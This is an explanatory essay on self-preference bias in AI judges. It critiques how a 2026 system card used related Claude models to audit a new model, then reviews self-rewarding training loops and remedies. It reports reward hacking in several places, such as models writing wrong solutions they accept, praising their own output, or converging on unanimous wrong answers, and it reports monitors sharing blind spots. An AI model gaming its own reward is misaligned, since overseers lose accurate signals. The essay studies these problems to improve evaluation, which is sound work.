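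Anthropic's May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 relies heavily on other Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from the new model's training and rated them for worrying behaviour. In the main behavioural audit, Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals each investigated the new model in about 1,300 scenarios, most of them written by people. Opus 4.7 also scored about 1,000 conversations for how well the new model followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Mythos Preview also reviewed a draft of the alignment assessment.

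These models come from the same developer and have similar training, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If Opus 4.7 doesn't classify a habit as a fault, it will not flag it in training transcripts, look for it in an audit or mark it down in a conversation. Three checks by models that miss the same faults provide little more assurance than one.

Opus 4.7 graded the constitution test, and Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may reflect the grader's biases. It doubts that this explains much of Opus 4.8's strong result, citing the label test it also ran on Mythos Preview, in which Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias in any of the four versions. But Opus 4.7, the model that did the grading, favoured Claude's name by up to 0.4 points out of ten.

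A bias of that size probably didn't decide the comparison, because all the models in it were Claude models and would have received the same bonus. But the label test doesn't address the objection about shared blind spots. It changes only the name on a transcript, so a grader that overlooks a fault under both names still gets a perfect score.

Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that now maintains Petri, and the UK AI Security Institute used Petri to test Opus 4.8 and other models, with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as investigators. They averaged the scores of three judges, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 was the best-behaved publicly available model on nearly every measure, so its good results are unlikely to come only from leniency by Claude graders. However, Opus 4.7 still supplied a third of each averaged score, and the run used only about a quarter as many scenarios as Anthropic's audit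 and included no real tools.

Human reviewers could mark the faults in a sample of transcripts from Claude and from other companies' models, to test whether Claude graders tend to miss the kinds of faults Claude makes. If Claude graders missed more of Claude's faults than other graders did, but caught the other models' faults equally well, the developer would know roughly how much its own graders understate Claude's failure rate.

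## Effects on models that improve by their own judgements

A faulty judge does more damage when a system keeps using its verdicts to improve itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise the agent's score. The agent had correctly flagged missing tax clauses, but a labelling bug made this look like an error, so the program deleted the tax rules from the instructions. The bug would have produced one wrong score in a single test, but here it made the agent worse at its job even as its score rose.

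Self-preference can enter the improvement process when the same model writes and judges the answers. The model may revise a single answer in response to its own criticism, or it may train on its own grades.

### Revising an answer without training

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the basic procedure for self-refinement:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, criticises the answer. The criticism should identify a specific fault and suggest a fix.
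3. The model rewrites the answer with the earlier drafts and criticisms in view.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the criticism signals that the answer is good enough or the rounds run out. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four.

For instance, a model that has to add the numbers from 1 to n may first write a program that adds them one by one, then criticise it as slow and replace it with the formula n(n + 1)/2.

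The benefit of refinement depended heavily on the task. GPT-4's refined replies in conversations won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts, but refinement raised its score on maths problems only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models rarely detected their mistakes in maths, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When outside feedback showed whether an answer was wrong, the gain in maths rose to more than five points.

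### Higher scores without better answers

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, ran the procedure for ten rounds and kept a new draft only if the model scored it higher than the old one. They measured

bias = average of (model's score − true score)

The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A translation lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, to a minimum of −25. Most of the true scores came from an automatic metric that compares a translation with one by a human. As a check, a graduate student marked 50 of each model's Yoruba translations from before and after refinement.

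| Model | Human score, first draft | Human score, round 10 | Own score, first draft | Own score, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 |

GPT-4's bias grew from 8.06 to 14.6 points, although its translations did not improve. One source sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4's first draft described four rats that had developed diabetes. Both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the draft −11. After two revisions, the mistranslation remained, but "At this point" had become "Presently" and "he added" had become "he elaborated". The human rater again gave −11, while GPT-4 gave a perfect 0. By another metric, the translations became more fluent, so the models may have mistaken smoother English for greater accuracy.

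This bias isn't necessarily self-preference, because a model with weak Yoruba could miss errors in anyone's translation. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by having the models score translations from a separate system. GPT-4 and Gemini initially scored those translations too low. After each model paraphrased the translations, the scores it gave rose relative to the true scores, even though paraphrasing had lowered the quality. This suggests that the models prefer their own style.

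Picking the highest-scoring draft also inflates the scores. Suppose a fair judge scores eleven equally good drafts, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 3 points. The winning draft will be overrated by about 4.8 points on average, because it wins by having the largest error in its favour. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found this kind of overestimate in loops run with Qwen models and in two widely used tools for improving prompts. Some of the growth in Xu and colleagues' figures would therefore have occurred without any favouritism.

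The same problem affects their evidence on self-rewarding training. They had three open models translate each sentence up to 32 times, and each model picked the translation it scored highest. Llama 2 7B's bias rose from 8.75 points with one translation to 20.9 with the best of 32. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites their paper for the claim that self-rewarding training amplifies self-preference. But this experiment involved no training, and picking the best of 32 inflates even a fair judge's scores.

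### Training on the model's own grades

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, did train a model on its own verdicts. They started with Llama 2 70B and taught it to answer questions from 3,200 human-written examples. They also gave it 1,630 examples of judging, keeping only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. Each round then went as follows:

1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
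2. It grades every answer out of 5, three times, and averages the grades.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a pair, one preferred and one rejected.
4. DPO training on these pairs produces a new model, which does the writing and grading in the next round.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the model from the first round beat its predecessor on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%. The model from the second round beat the first-round model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. Three of the researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and saw the same progress. The model also became a slightly better judge, ranking pairs of answers as people did 78.7% of the time before the first round and 81.7% after the second.

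Some of the improvement may reflect the judges' preferences. The average length of the answers more than doubled over the two rounds. The grading instructions also awarded a point for answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so the training deliberately rewarded answers for showing signs that an AI had written them. Accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually.

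In *CREAM* (2024), the gains levelled off almost at once. A Llama 3 model trained on its own judgements slipped by 0.5 to 0.6 points on four of five benchmarks in the second round. The paper's method, also called CREAM, compares how the current model and its predecessor rank answers, and gives less weight to rankings on which they differ. With it, the model kept improving on all five benchmarks. Because the method relies on disagreement between the two versions, it can't detect a preference that both share.

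Other fixes try to improve the judge. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model also grades its own judgements and trains on those grades, with a control on length. This worked better than plain self-rewarding, but the gains slowed in later rounds, according to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a maths solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in maths.

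### One preference over ten rounds

Suppose a model judges its own answers, which are all equally good, and prefers those with familiar wording. One round of training on this preference raises the old policy's probabilities to the power 1 + b/τ.

Suppose a model uses one of two equally good phrasings 60% of the time and the other 40%, and b/τ is 0.25. Each round starts from the policy that the last round produced. If the judge is a frozen copy of the original model, every round adds the same amount to the exponent:

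π₁₀ ∝ π₀^(1 + 10 × 0.25) = π₀^3.5

If the judge is the latest version of the model, every round multiplies the exponent instead:

π₁₀ ∝ π₀^(1.25^10) ≈ π₀^9.3

The odds of the more common phrasing start at 60/40, or 1.5. Raising 1.5 to these powers gives odds of about 4.1 with the frozen judge and 44 with the updated one.

| Rounds | Share of the commoner phrasing, frozen judge | Share, updated judge |
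|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 3 | 67.0% | 68.8% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 80.5% | 97.8% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that training reaches the optimum every time and that nothing else affects the choice of phrasing. Still, they suggest that short experiments will miss much of the problem, since the two judges differ by less than two points after three rounds.

A difference in quality can reverse the drift. In this example, if the rarer phrasing is better by more than b × ln 1.5, or about 0.41b, the updated judge moves the policy towards it, and does so faster in later rounds. The feedback can therefore amplify either an improvement or a quirk, depending on which is stronger at the start.

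Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse nearly the same process. They reward an answer by the log-probability the current model gives it, and they penalise moving away from that model. They prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. But they count a model as failing when it gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. By that standard, the 97.8% in the table is a success, and would be even if the other phrasing were better. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for models that reward their own majority answer. Training drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

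### Frozen and updated judges in an experiment

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B grade the safety of its own answers, deliberately corrupted some of the first round's labels, and trained the model on the result. To compare the two kinds of judge, they then continued for two more rounds, once with the updated model as judge and once with a frozen copy of the original. GPT-5 provided the reference judgments.

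When 72.1% of the first-round labels were correct, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points with the updated judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. When only 17.0% were correct, it fell by another 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. The gap between the two judges grew much faster than in the table above, probably because the bad labels damaged the model's general ability to judge as well as shifting its preferences.

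The errors in this experiment were random, whereas self-preference is a consistent bias, which a frozen judge would repeat every round. The experiment therefore shows that updating the judge can greatly amplify mistakes, but not how much self-preference would grow.

Without added errors, the same model improved over three rounds. The share of its answers that GPT-5 accepted rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and its agreement with GPT-5 as a judge rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. When 80.6% of the first-round labels were correct, the share of accepted answers rose by only 0.3 points, and when 76.3% were correct, it fell by 6.1 points. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B agreed with GPT-5 only 71.8% of the time at the start, and its share of accepted answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% even without added errors.

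### Mathematics and code compared with open-ended writing

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that how far a model can improve itself is limited by how its answers are checked. The limit is highest when the check is running a program or verifying a proof, lower when it is a trained judge, and lowest when it is the model's own confidence. Models can therefore improve further in mathematics and code, where programs can be run and proofs verified. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that strong judges often choose their own wrong answers. An answer key can correct these errors.

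Many loops that train models on maths nevertheless use no answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model solves each problem several times, and training rewards the solutions that reach the most common answer. This helps as long as the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested this majority-vote reward, and another based on the model's confidence, in prolonged training. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in maths, remained stable with the majority-vote reward, and even it collapsed after about 200 steps with the confidence reward.

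*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes how majority voting can fail. The model learns to put the same wrong answer in the final answer box every time, which guarantees a unanimous vote, while the reasoning before it stays largely intact. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that even when the vote is wrong, majority-vote rewards can push a model in much the same direction as verified answers do.

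Running code checks a model's output independently of the model's own judgement, but it checks only what the tests measure. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) had agents repeatedly optimise code, then checked the results under more realistic conditions. In 73.8% of the tasks on graphics-chip programs and 46.8% of those on algorithms, the score the agents were optimising rose without any real gain.

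Open-ended writing has no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether a model scores its own text highly because the text is good or because the model prefers its own style. Self-refinement also produced some of its largest gains in this kind of task, so the results that look best are often the hardest to check. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) compares a model's scores with human scores as the model revises essays using its own feedback. The model and the human annotators follow the same scoring criteria, so different instructions can't explain a growing gap between their scores.

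### What stops the drift

A small number of checkable answers can be enough to stop a model from exploiting its own judgements. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward from its own evaluations kept rising while its accuracy collapsed, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that it would accept as correct. Supplying the true answers for 1% of the prompts kept the training stable. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model raised its reward more crudely, by adding praise for its own output. Part of the solution was to base some of the reward on a rule-based program that checks the content.

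In Yuan and colleagues' study, training on judging examples based on human rankings raised the judge's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-rewarding rounds that followed added only three percentage points.

Outside feedback also made self-refinement work in Xu and colleagues' experiment. They replaced the model's criticism with feedback from a program that could see a human translation. The program pointed out errors without giving the corrections, and translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved. After two revisions, GPT-4's translation of the mice example was almost correct. The method has little practical use, though, because it requires a human translation, which would make the model's unnecessary.

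Fresh outside text would slow the drift in the ten-round example but would not remove its cause. Suppose a fifth of the text that shapes each new model comes from writers who still use the two phrasings 60% and 40% of the time. With an updated judge, the more common phrasing would level off at about 80% instead of approaching 100%. Penalising distance from the *original* model in every round, rather than from the latest one, would have a stronger effect. The exponent would level off at 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, and the more common phrasing's share at about 63%.

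*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* notes that early stopping limits the damage but doesn't fix the judge's weakness. Deciding when to stop also requires an outside measure, because the model's own scores may still be rising. For this, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* recommends testing the first and last versions on 64 items that played no part in selection. The test used only a tenth of the evaluation budget, removed the bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

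### Improvement despite a biased judge

A model can improve by its own judgements even if it overrates everything it writes, because raising every draft's score by the same amount doesn't change which draft scores highest. It chooses a worse draft only when its bias differs between drafts by more than their quality does.

In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the models had to write a text containing about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 overrated its progress, but the share of its texts that contained every word still rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round. A missing word is easy to spot, so the model's criticism was useful even though its scores were too high. Yuan and colleagues' judge disagreed with people on about a fifth of pairs, but human readers still found that the model improved. Training only on the best- and worst-graded of four answers probably helped, because a judge is less likely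 to reverse a large difference in quality than a small one.

A shared bonus can still do harm when the loop compares a score with a fixed threshold. If the judge adds 2 points to every draft's score and the model stops revising at 8, a draft that deserves only 6 will pass.

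## Ways to reduce the bias and how well they work

A remedy can change the text the judge reads, the judge itself, the choice of judges, or the verdicts afterwards. Any of these can appear to work just by making a judge vote against its own answer more often, whether or not that answer is better. A fair test therefore has to count both the undeserved wins and the deserved wins that a remedy removes.

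### Changing what the judge reads

Hiding the producer's name takes almost no effort and removes the effect of stated authorship, but it leaves the cues in the text and would have done little in the medical study. A text's place in the conversation can also imply its author. Showing the text in a new conversation removes that cue but requires a second call to the model.

To make a judge's own answers harder to recognize by their wording, Mahbub and Feng had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, avoiding words from the question and common words such as "the". The judge then compared the edited answer with the rival model's original one. When the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, the edits raised the share of correct choices by Mistral Small 24B from 26.8% to 33.5%. Three other judges (Kimi K2, GPT-OSS 20B and GLM-4.5-Air) each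 improved by a little over three percentage points. In 2,500 blind comparisons, human annotators found no difference in quality between the original and edited answers.

These gains are modest, since Mistral still preferred its own wrong answer two times out of three. The edits also reduced accuracy when the judge's own answer was right. Across both kinds of case, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, even though it had overrated its own answers, giving them a win rate of 73% when the correct rate was 66%.

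Some of these judges may not have favoured their own answers in the first place. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the reading test with three judges, replacing each judge's wrong answers with wrong answers by other models. Llama 4 Scout picked its own wrong answers 6.5 points more often than the substitutes, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B picked their own 6.5 and 7.6 points less often. For those two, an edit that makes the judge's own answer less attractive improves accuracy when that answer is wrong, but it doesn't correct any self-preference.

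The method worked on code too. Mahbub and Feng took programs written by two Llama judges and had Qwen3-Coder rewrite them in a different programming style. They kept the comments and discarded any rewrite that changed a program's output. When the judge's program was wrong and the rival's was right, the judge's accuracy rose or stayed the same in all 12 pairings of judge and rival. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 23% to 55%. Judging by the percentages, each pairing had at most a few dozen programs, so the individual gains are uncertain.

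### Why rewording can fail

Replacing more of the style does not necessarily remove more of the bias. As described earlier, harmful self-preference rose when judges paraphrased the rival's answer into their own wording. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge holding the belief that the answer expresses, which rewording doesn't change.

A simple model shows how this works. Let the log-odds that the judge picks its own answer be

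s + a + q

where s is the advantage of familiar style, a is the advantage of agreeing with the judge's belief, and q is how much better the answer is argued. In cases where the judge's answer is wrong, a is usually positive, because the judge gave that answer in the first place. Suppose s = 0.5, a = 1.5 and q = −1. The judge picks its own wrong answer 73% of the time. Removing the style advantage lowers this only to 62%.

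Shared belief explains why the bias survives paraphrasing, but not why it increased. For the bias to increase, the paraphrase must have removed something from the rival's answer. It may have weakened the argument, and the human check of the synonym edits does not rule this out.

Mahbub and Feng also tested whether style can matter more than belief by swapping the explanations. The judge saw its own wrong choice with the rival's explanation, and the rival's correct choice with an explanation the judge had written. The three larger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice. This suggests that wording can outweigh belief, although larger models may also write more convincing explanations.

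Anyone who rewrites the answers should have a third model rewrite both. Editing only the judge's answer requires knowing which one that is, and any damage from the edit affects only that answer. Rewriting both answers in a common style reduced the measured bias in the experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, but it takes an extra generation for every answer, and the rewriter may correct or introduce mistakes.

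### Rubrics, reasoning and separate criteria

A detailed rubric replaces an overall verdict with yes-or-no questions, which should make the judgment less subjective. Pombal and colleagues tested this with questions that a program could also answer. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts, the judge assessed whether an output followed simple instructions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it predicted whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests.

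The self-preference ratio is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. It was clearly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges on programming, but for only two on simple instructions. On programming, it was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct, but the ratio can be this large even when errors are rare. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' would have a ratio of 20.

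GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot than other models'. When Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains some of the excess, but probably not most of it.

Subjective rubrics allow more favouritism. On HealthBench, which has about 48,600 rubric items for 5,000 medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9. These figures adjust for each judge's general leniency and use the majority vote of five judges as the standard. Items about communication and emergency referrals increased self-preference more than items about accuracy did. So did negative items, which describe something an answer should not do.

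Judges showed less self-preference when they graded with a rubric than when they chose between two answers. But on IFEval, a single overall score reduced self-preference about as much as a rubric did, so most of the benefit may come from not comparing the answers side by side. Rubrics are also expensive, because HealthBench averages about ten items per conversation and judging each one separately takes about ten calls per answer. Dropping items on which judges disagree reduced the bias further on IFEval, but on a medical benchmark this could remove important items just because they are hard to grade.

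More reasoning again made judges more accurate without making them fairer. With its default settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of the IFEval items correctly and had a ratio of 0.98. Low reasoning effort raised its accuracy to 92% and its ratio to 1.56, and high effort gave a ratio of 1.63. This can happen when reasoning corrects more of a judge's errors on other models' work than on its own. For example, if a judge wrongly passes 20% of its own failures and 20% of others' at first, then 12% and 8% with more reasoning, it makes fewer errors on both, but its ratio rises from 1 to 1.5.

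Yang and colleagues' judge still compares two answers side by side, but it chooses between them separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of the five wins. A familiar layout might sway the judge's overall impression, but it should matter less when the judge is deciding which answer is more accurate. The method needs only a new prompt, though the longer output costs more.

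In four models that had strongly favoured themselves, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. Most of that drop came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three must have averaged a drop of only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5% figure. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before an ordinary verdict sometimes raised the bias slightly.

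Majority voting can also increase the bias. If a judge leans towards its own answer on every criterion and picks it 60% of the time on each, independently, the majority will favour that answer 68% of the time. The method therefore works only if the bias is weak or absent on most of the criteria. The bias measure also counts only choices that stay the same when the answers swap order, so it would fall if the new prompt merely made the judge less consistent. The judges could still recognise much better answers, but the pairs in that test were easy, with scores at least 2.5 points apart out of ten.

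### Training and steering the judge

Developers with access to a model's parameters can intervene more directly. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families supplied the gold judgments. The researchers then tried to correct the judge in several ways:

- A prompt reminded it of self-preference bias.
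- DPO trained it on examples of deserved wins, undeserved wins and correct votes for the rival.
- An averaged steering vector came from subtracting the judge's average activations on biased verdicts from those on unbiased ones.
- An optimised steering vector came from adjusting a vector until it made the judge choose the rival's summary in selected biased cases.

The reminder reversed no undeserved wins. The table shows the share of verdicts that the other methods reversed. Its last column applies those rates to the invented judge from the earlier measurement section, which chose correctly in 78 of 100 pairs.

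| Method | Undeserved own wins reversed | Deserved own wins reversed | Correct votes for rival reversed | Correct choices by invented judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% | 78 |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 56 |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 41 |
| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% | 20 |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% | 39 |

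The last column leaves out six pairs where the invented judge wrongly chose the rival, because the study has no reversal rate for such cases. Including them could add at most six correct choices, and the headline figure of 97% would still be misleading. The averaged vectors mostly made the judge choose the other summary, and the optimised ones reversed about half or more of its correct verdicts. DPO removed only half of the undeserved wins but would leave the invented judge as accurate as before, with much less net favouritism.

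These results come from one small judge, one rival and one kind of text. Steering also requires access to activations, which users of commercial models don't have. Fine-tuning on gold judgments from other models teaches the judge whatever preferences those models share.

A gentler option is to read the judge's activations without changing them. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict human preferences from these activations. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is worse, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while the probes reached 84.6%. Much of the probes' accuracy was due to length, since always picking the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%.

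With the same number of human labels, fine-tuning a small set of added parameters worked better than a probe. In one comparison, average accuracy was 55.0% for the original verdicts, 63.4% for the probe and 72.4% for the fine-tuned judges. Fine-tuning all of a larger judge's parameters cut its accuracy on a safety test from 71.6% to 56.9%, though Mukherjee and Sitaram had not tuned the training settings. The probes gave no advantage on rubric tasks. The study covered position and length bias, so whether a probe can also correct for authorship bias is an open question.

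### Panels of judges

A panel limits the influence of any one judge. If one of five judges picks its own answer 70% of the time against an equally good rival, and the other four choose evenly, the majority picks that answer 57.5% of the time. But if all five favor that answer, voting amplifies the bias, just as it does when one judge votes on five criteria and leans the same way on all of them.

Pombal and colleagues formed a panel of the largest judge from each of five model families. The panel significantly reduced self-preference for four of its five members on programming, but for none of them on simple instructions. The table gives the ratio for each model's own programs, first with the model as the only judge and then with the panel.

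| Producer | Judging itself | Judged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |

Self-preference probably does not explain most of the remaining ratio for GPT-5, since GPT-5 had only one of the five votes. Its failures are probably harder to spot than other models', and Gemma's are probably easier. The panel still gives GPT-5 an undeserved advantage, but this comes from the panel's limited ability, and adding more judges of the same kind would not remove it.

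The judges also made some of the same mistakes. On tests that every model's program had failed, the only correct verdict was "fail", so judges could agree beyond chance only by making the same errors. Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.15 on the programming benchmark and 0.31 on the simple-instruction benchmark. Panels work least well where the judges share such errors or preferences, as with the shared preference for machine-written product descriptions.

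It is less clear which judges make a good panel. Pombal and colleagues credit the benefit mainly to accurate members and partly to variety. But their regression predicts the average self-preference of members judging alone, not the self-preference of the panel's vote. It also associates more accurate members with more self-preference. The evidence supports using judges from several model families, but it does not show that the most accurate judges form the fairest panel.

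A five-judge panel costs about five times as much as one judge. A cheaper version assigns each comparison to a single judge from outside both producers' families, but differences in judges' strictness can then skew the results. Suppose three equally good models grade one another, and judge A gives everyone 8 while judges B and C give everyone 7. If no model may grade itself, A's answers average 7 while B's and C's average 7.5. Excluding self-judgments therefore puts A at a half-point disadvantage unless whoever runs the evaluation corrects for each judge's leniency.

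### Correcting the verdicts

The evaluator can make that correction by subtracting the leniency and own-model premium estimated by the matrix model described earlier. This requires no new verdicts if every judge has already scored every producer, but it does not remove any preference that all the judges share.

Another method corrects the rating system. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, start from Elo ratings, in which a comparison changes a model's rating by

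K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much each comparison counts. Their method, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, has a small neural network choose K for each comparison and replace the result with a value between 0 and 1. The network compares the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It can therefore give less weight to a win by an answer that resembles the judge's writing. It learns by moving each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges, without human labels.

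Ten models served as both competitors and judges, and the team trained the network on 450,000 verdicts. On 100 new prompts, judges originally rated themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges rated them. The method narrowed this range to between 15% lower and 4% higher. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

But averaging all ten judges' ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so anyone who already has the whole panel's verdicts would do better to average them. The method is most useful for making a single judge behave more like the panel later. Training took eight hours on one graphics card, but it also requires the panel's verdicts and the judge's own answer to every prompt.

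The study also shows that agreement among judges can be a misleading sign of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed slightly more with one another, but their correlation with human rankings fell to 0.510, below the original level. The researchers acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, the method may reinforce it.

A sample of human labels can correct biases that all the judges share. The simplest version is

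corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all pairs − (judge's win rate − human win rate on the labelled pairs)

Suppose the invented judge picks its own answer in 70% of 2,000 pairs. In a random sample of 200 of those pairs, the judge picks its own answer 70% of the time, while people pick that answer 60% of the time. Subtracting the 10-point difference gives a corrected win rate of 60%. Each producer needs its own correction, because applying the same one to all of them would leave the favouritism in place.

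The correction takes human time, and a poor judge saves little of it. The hypothetical judge errs on 22% of pairs, so the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, compared with about 3.5 using only the 200 human labels. If the judge erred on only 6% of pairs, the standard error would fall to about 2.0 points.

### References and executable checks

When an answer is objectively right or wrong, the best remedy is to stop relying on the judge's opinion. A reference solution, which greatly helped GPT-4 grade maths answers in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, also deals with cases where the judge shares the mistaken belief behind an answer. But if the judge or a related model writes the reference, the reference may contain the same error.

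Running the code removes the need for a judge to decide whether it works. A computer could have run every test that GPT-5 misjudged in the LiveCodeBench experiment. A practical approach is to have programs check whatever they can and use the judge only for questions such as whether the code is readable.

### Remedies for each route

| Route to the score | Remedies that act on it | What can remain |
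|---|---|---|
| Stated authorship | Remove names and revealing filenames | Cues in the text |
| Position in the judge's own turn | Show the text in a new conversation | Cues in the text |
| Recognition | Have a third model rewrite both answers; use an unrelated judge | Agreement with the content |
| Familiar wording | Rewrite both answers in one style; use a mixed panel | Styles that all judges like |
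| Shared developer or training data | Exclude related judges; correct for leniency | Undisclosed training on another company's output |
| Shared mistakes | Reference solutions, executable checks, human labels | Errors in the reference and gaps in the tests |
| Watermark | Use a judge from a provider with a different key | Any loss of quality that the watermark causes |

The watermark row is inferred from how watermarks work, because no study has yet measured the effect that remedy is meant to prevent. The other rows have some experimental support, but few studies have combined remedies. Removing names and using a new conversation are easy enough to do every time. The choice among the other remedies depends on which route is causing the bias.

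### A short audit

The following checks can help identify that route:

1. **Collect comparable answers.** Take the same prompts, drawn from the real task, and collect answers from the judge, a related model and several unrelated ones. Include some prompts with checkable answers, and run every comparison in both orders.
2. **Swap the labels.** Show each text with no name, with the judge's name and with a rival's name, including cases where the name is false. If differences between labels vary from text to text with a standard deviation of one point, detecting an average effect of 0.1 points takes about 800 texts for an 80% chance of success. A clear effect means that names must stay hidden.
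3. **Cross producers with judges.** Have every model score every producer without names. Adjust for each judge's leniency and each producer's general appeal, then see what a judge adds for itself and for its relatives. If it adds a clear bonus, use an unrelated judge or a panel.
4. **Compare with gold judgments.** Run the code, use a reference, or have people label a random sample. Count undeserved wins and undeserved losses separately. For open-ended tasks, Yang and colleagues' method of matching answers by quality is a cheaper substitute. Two strong models scored 2,000 answers for $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators, but any taste those two models share will affect the matching.
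5. **Replace the judge's wrong answers.** Put other models' wrong answers in their place, as Roytburg and colleagues did. If the judge accepts both equally often, it needs a reference solution more than it needs a remedy for favouritism. Detecting a five-point difference at an acceptance rate of about 40% takes roughly 1,500 questions if the two sets of votes are independent, and fewer if they tend to agree.
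6. **Test the remedy on new prompts.** Keep it only if it removes more undeserved wins than it destroys correct verdicts. Repeat the audit whenever the judge changes version, because its biases may change too.
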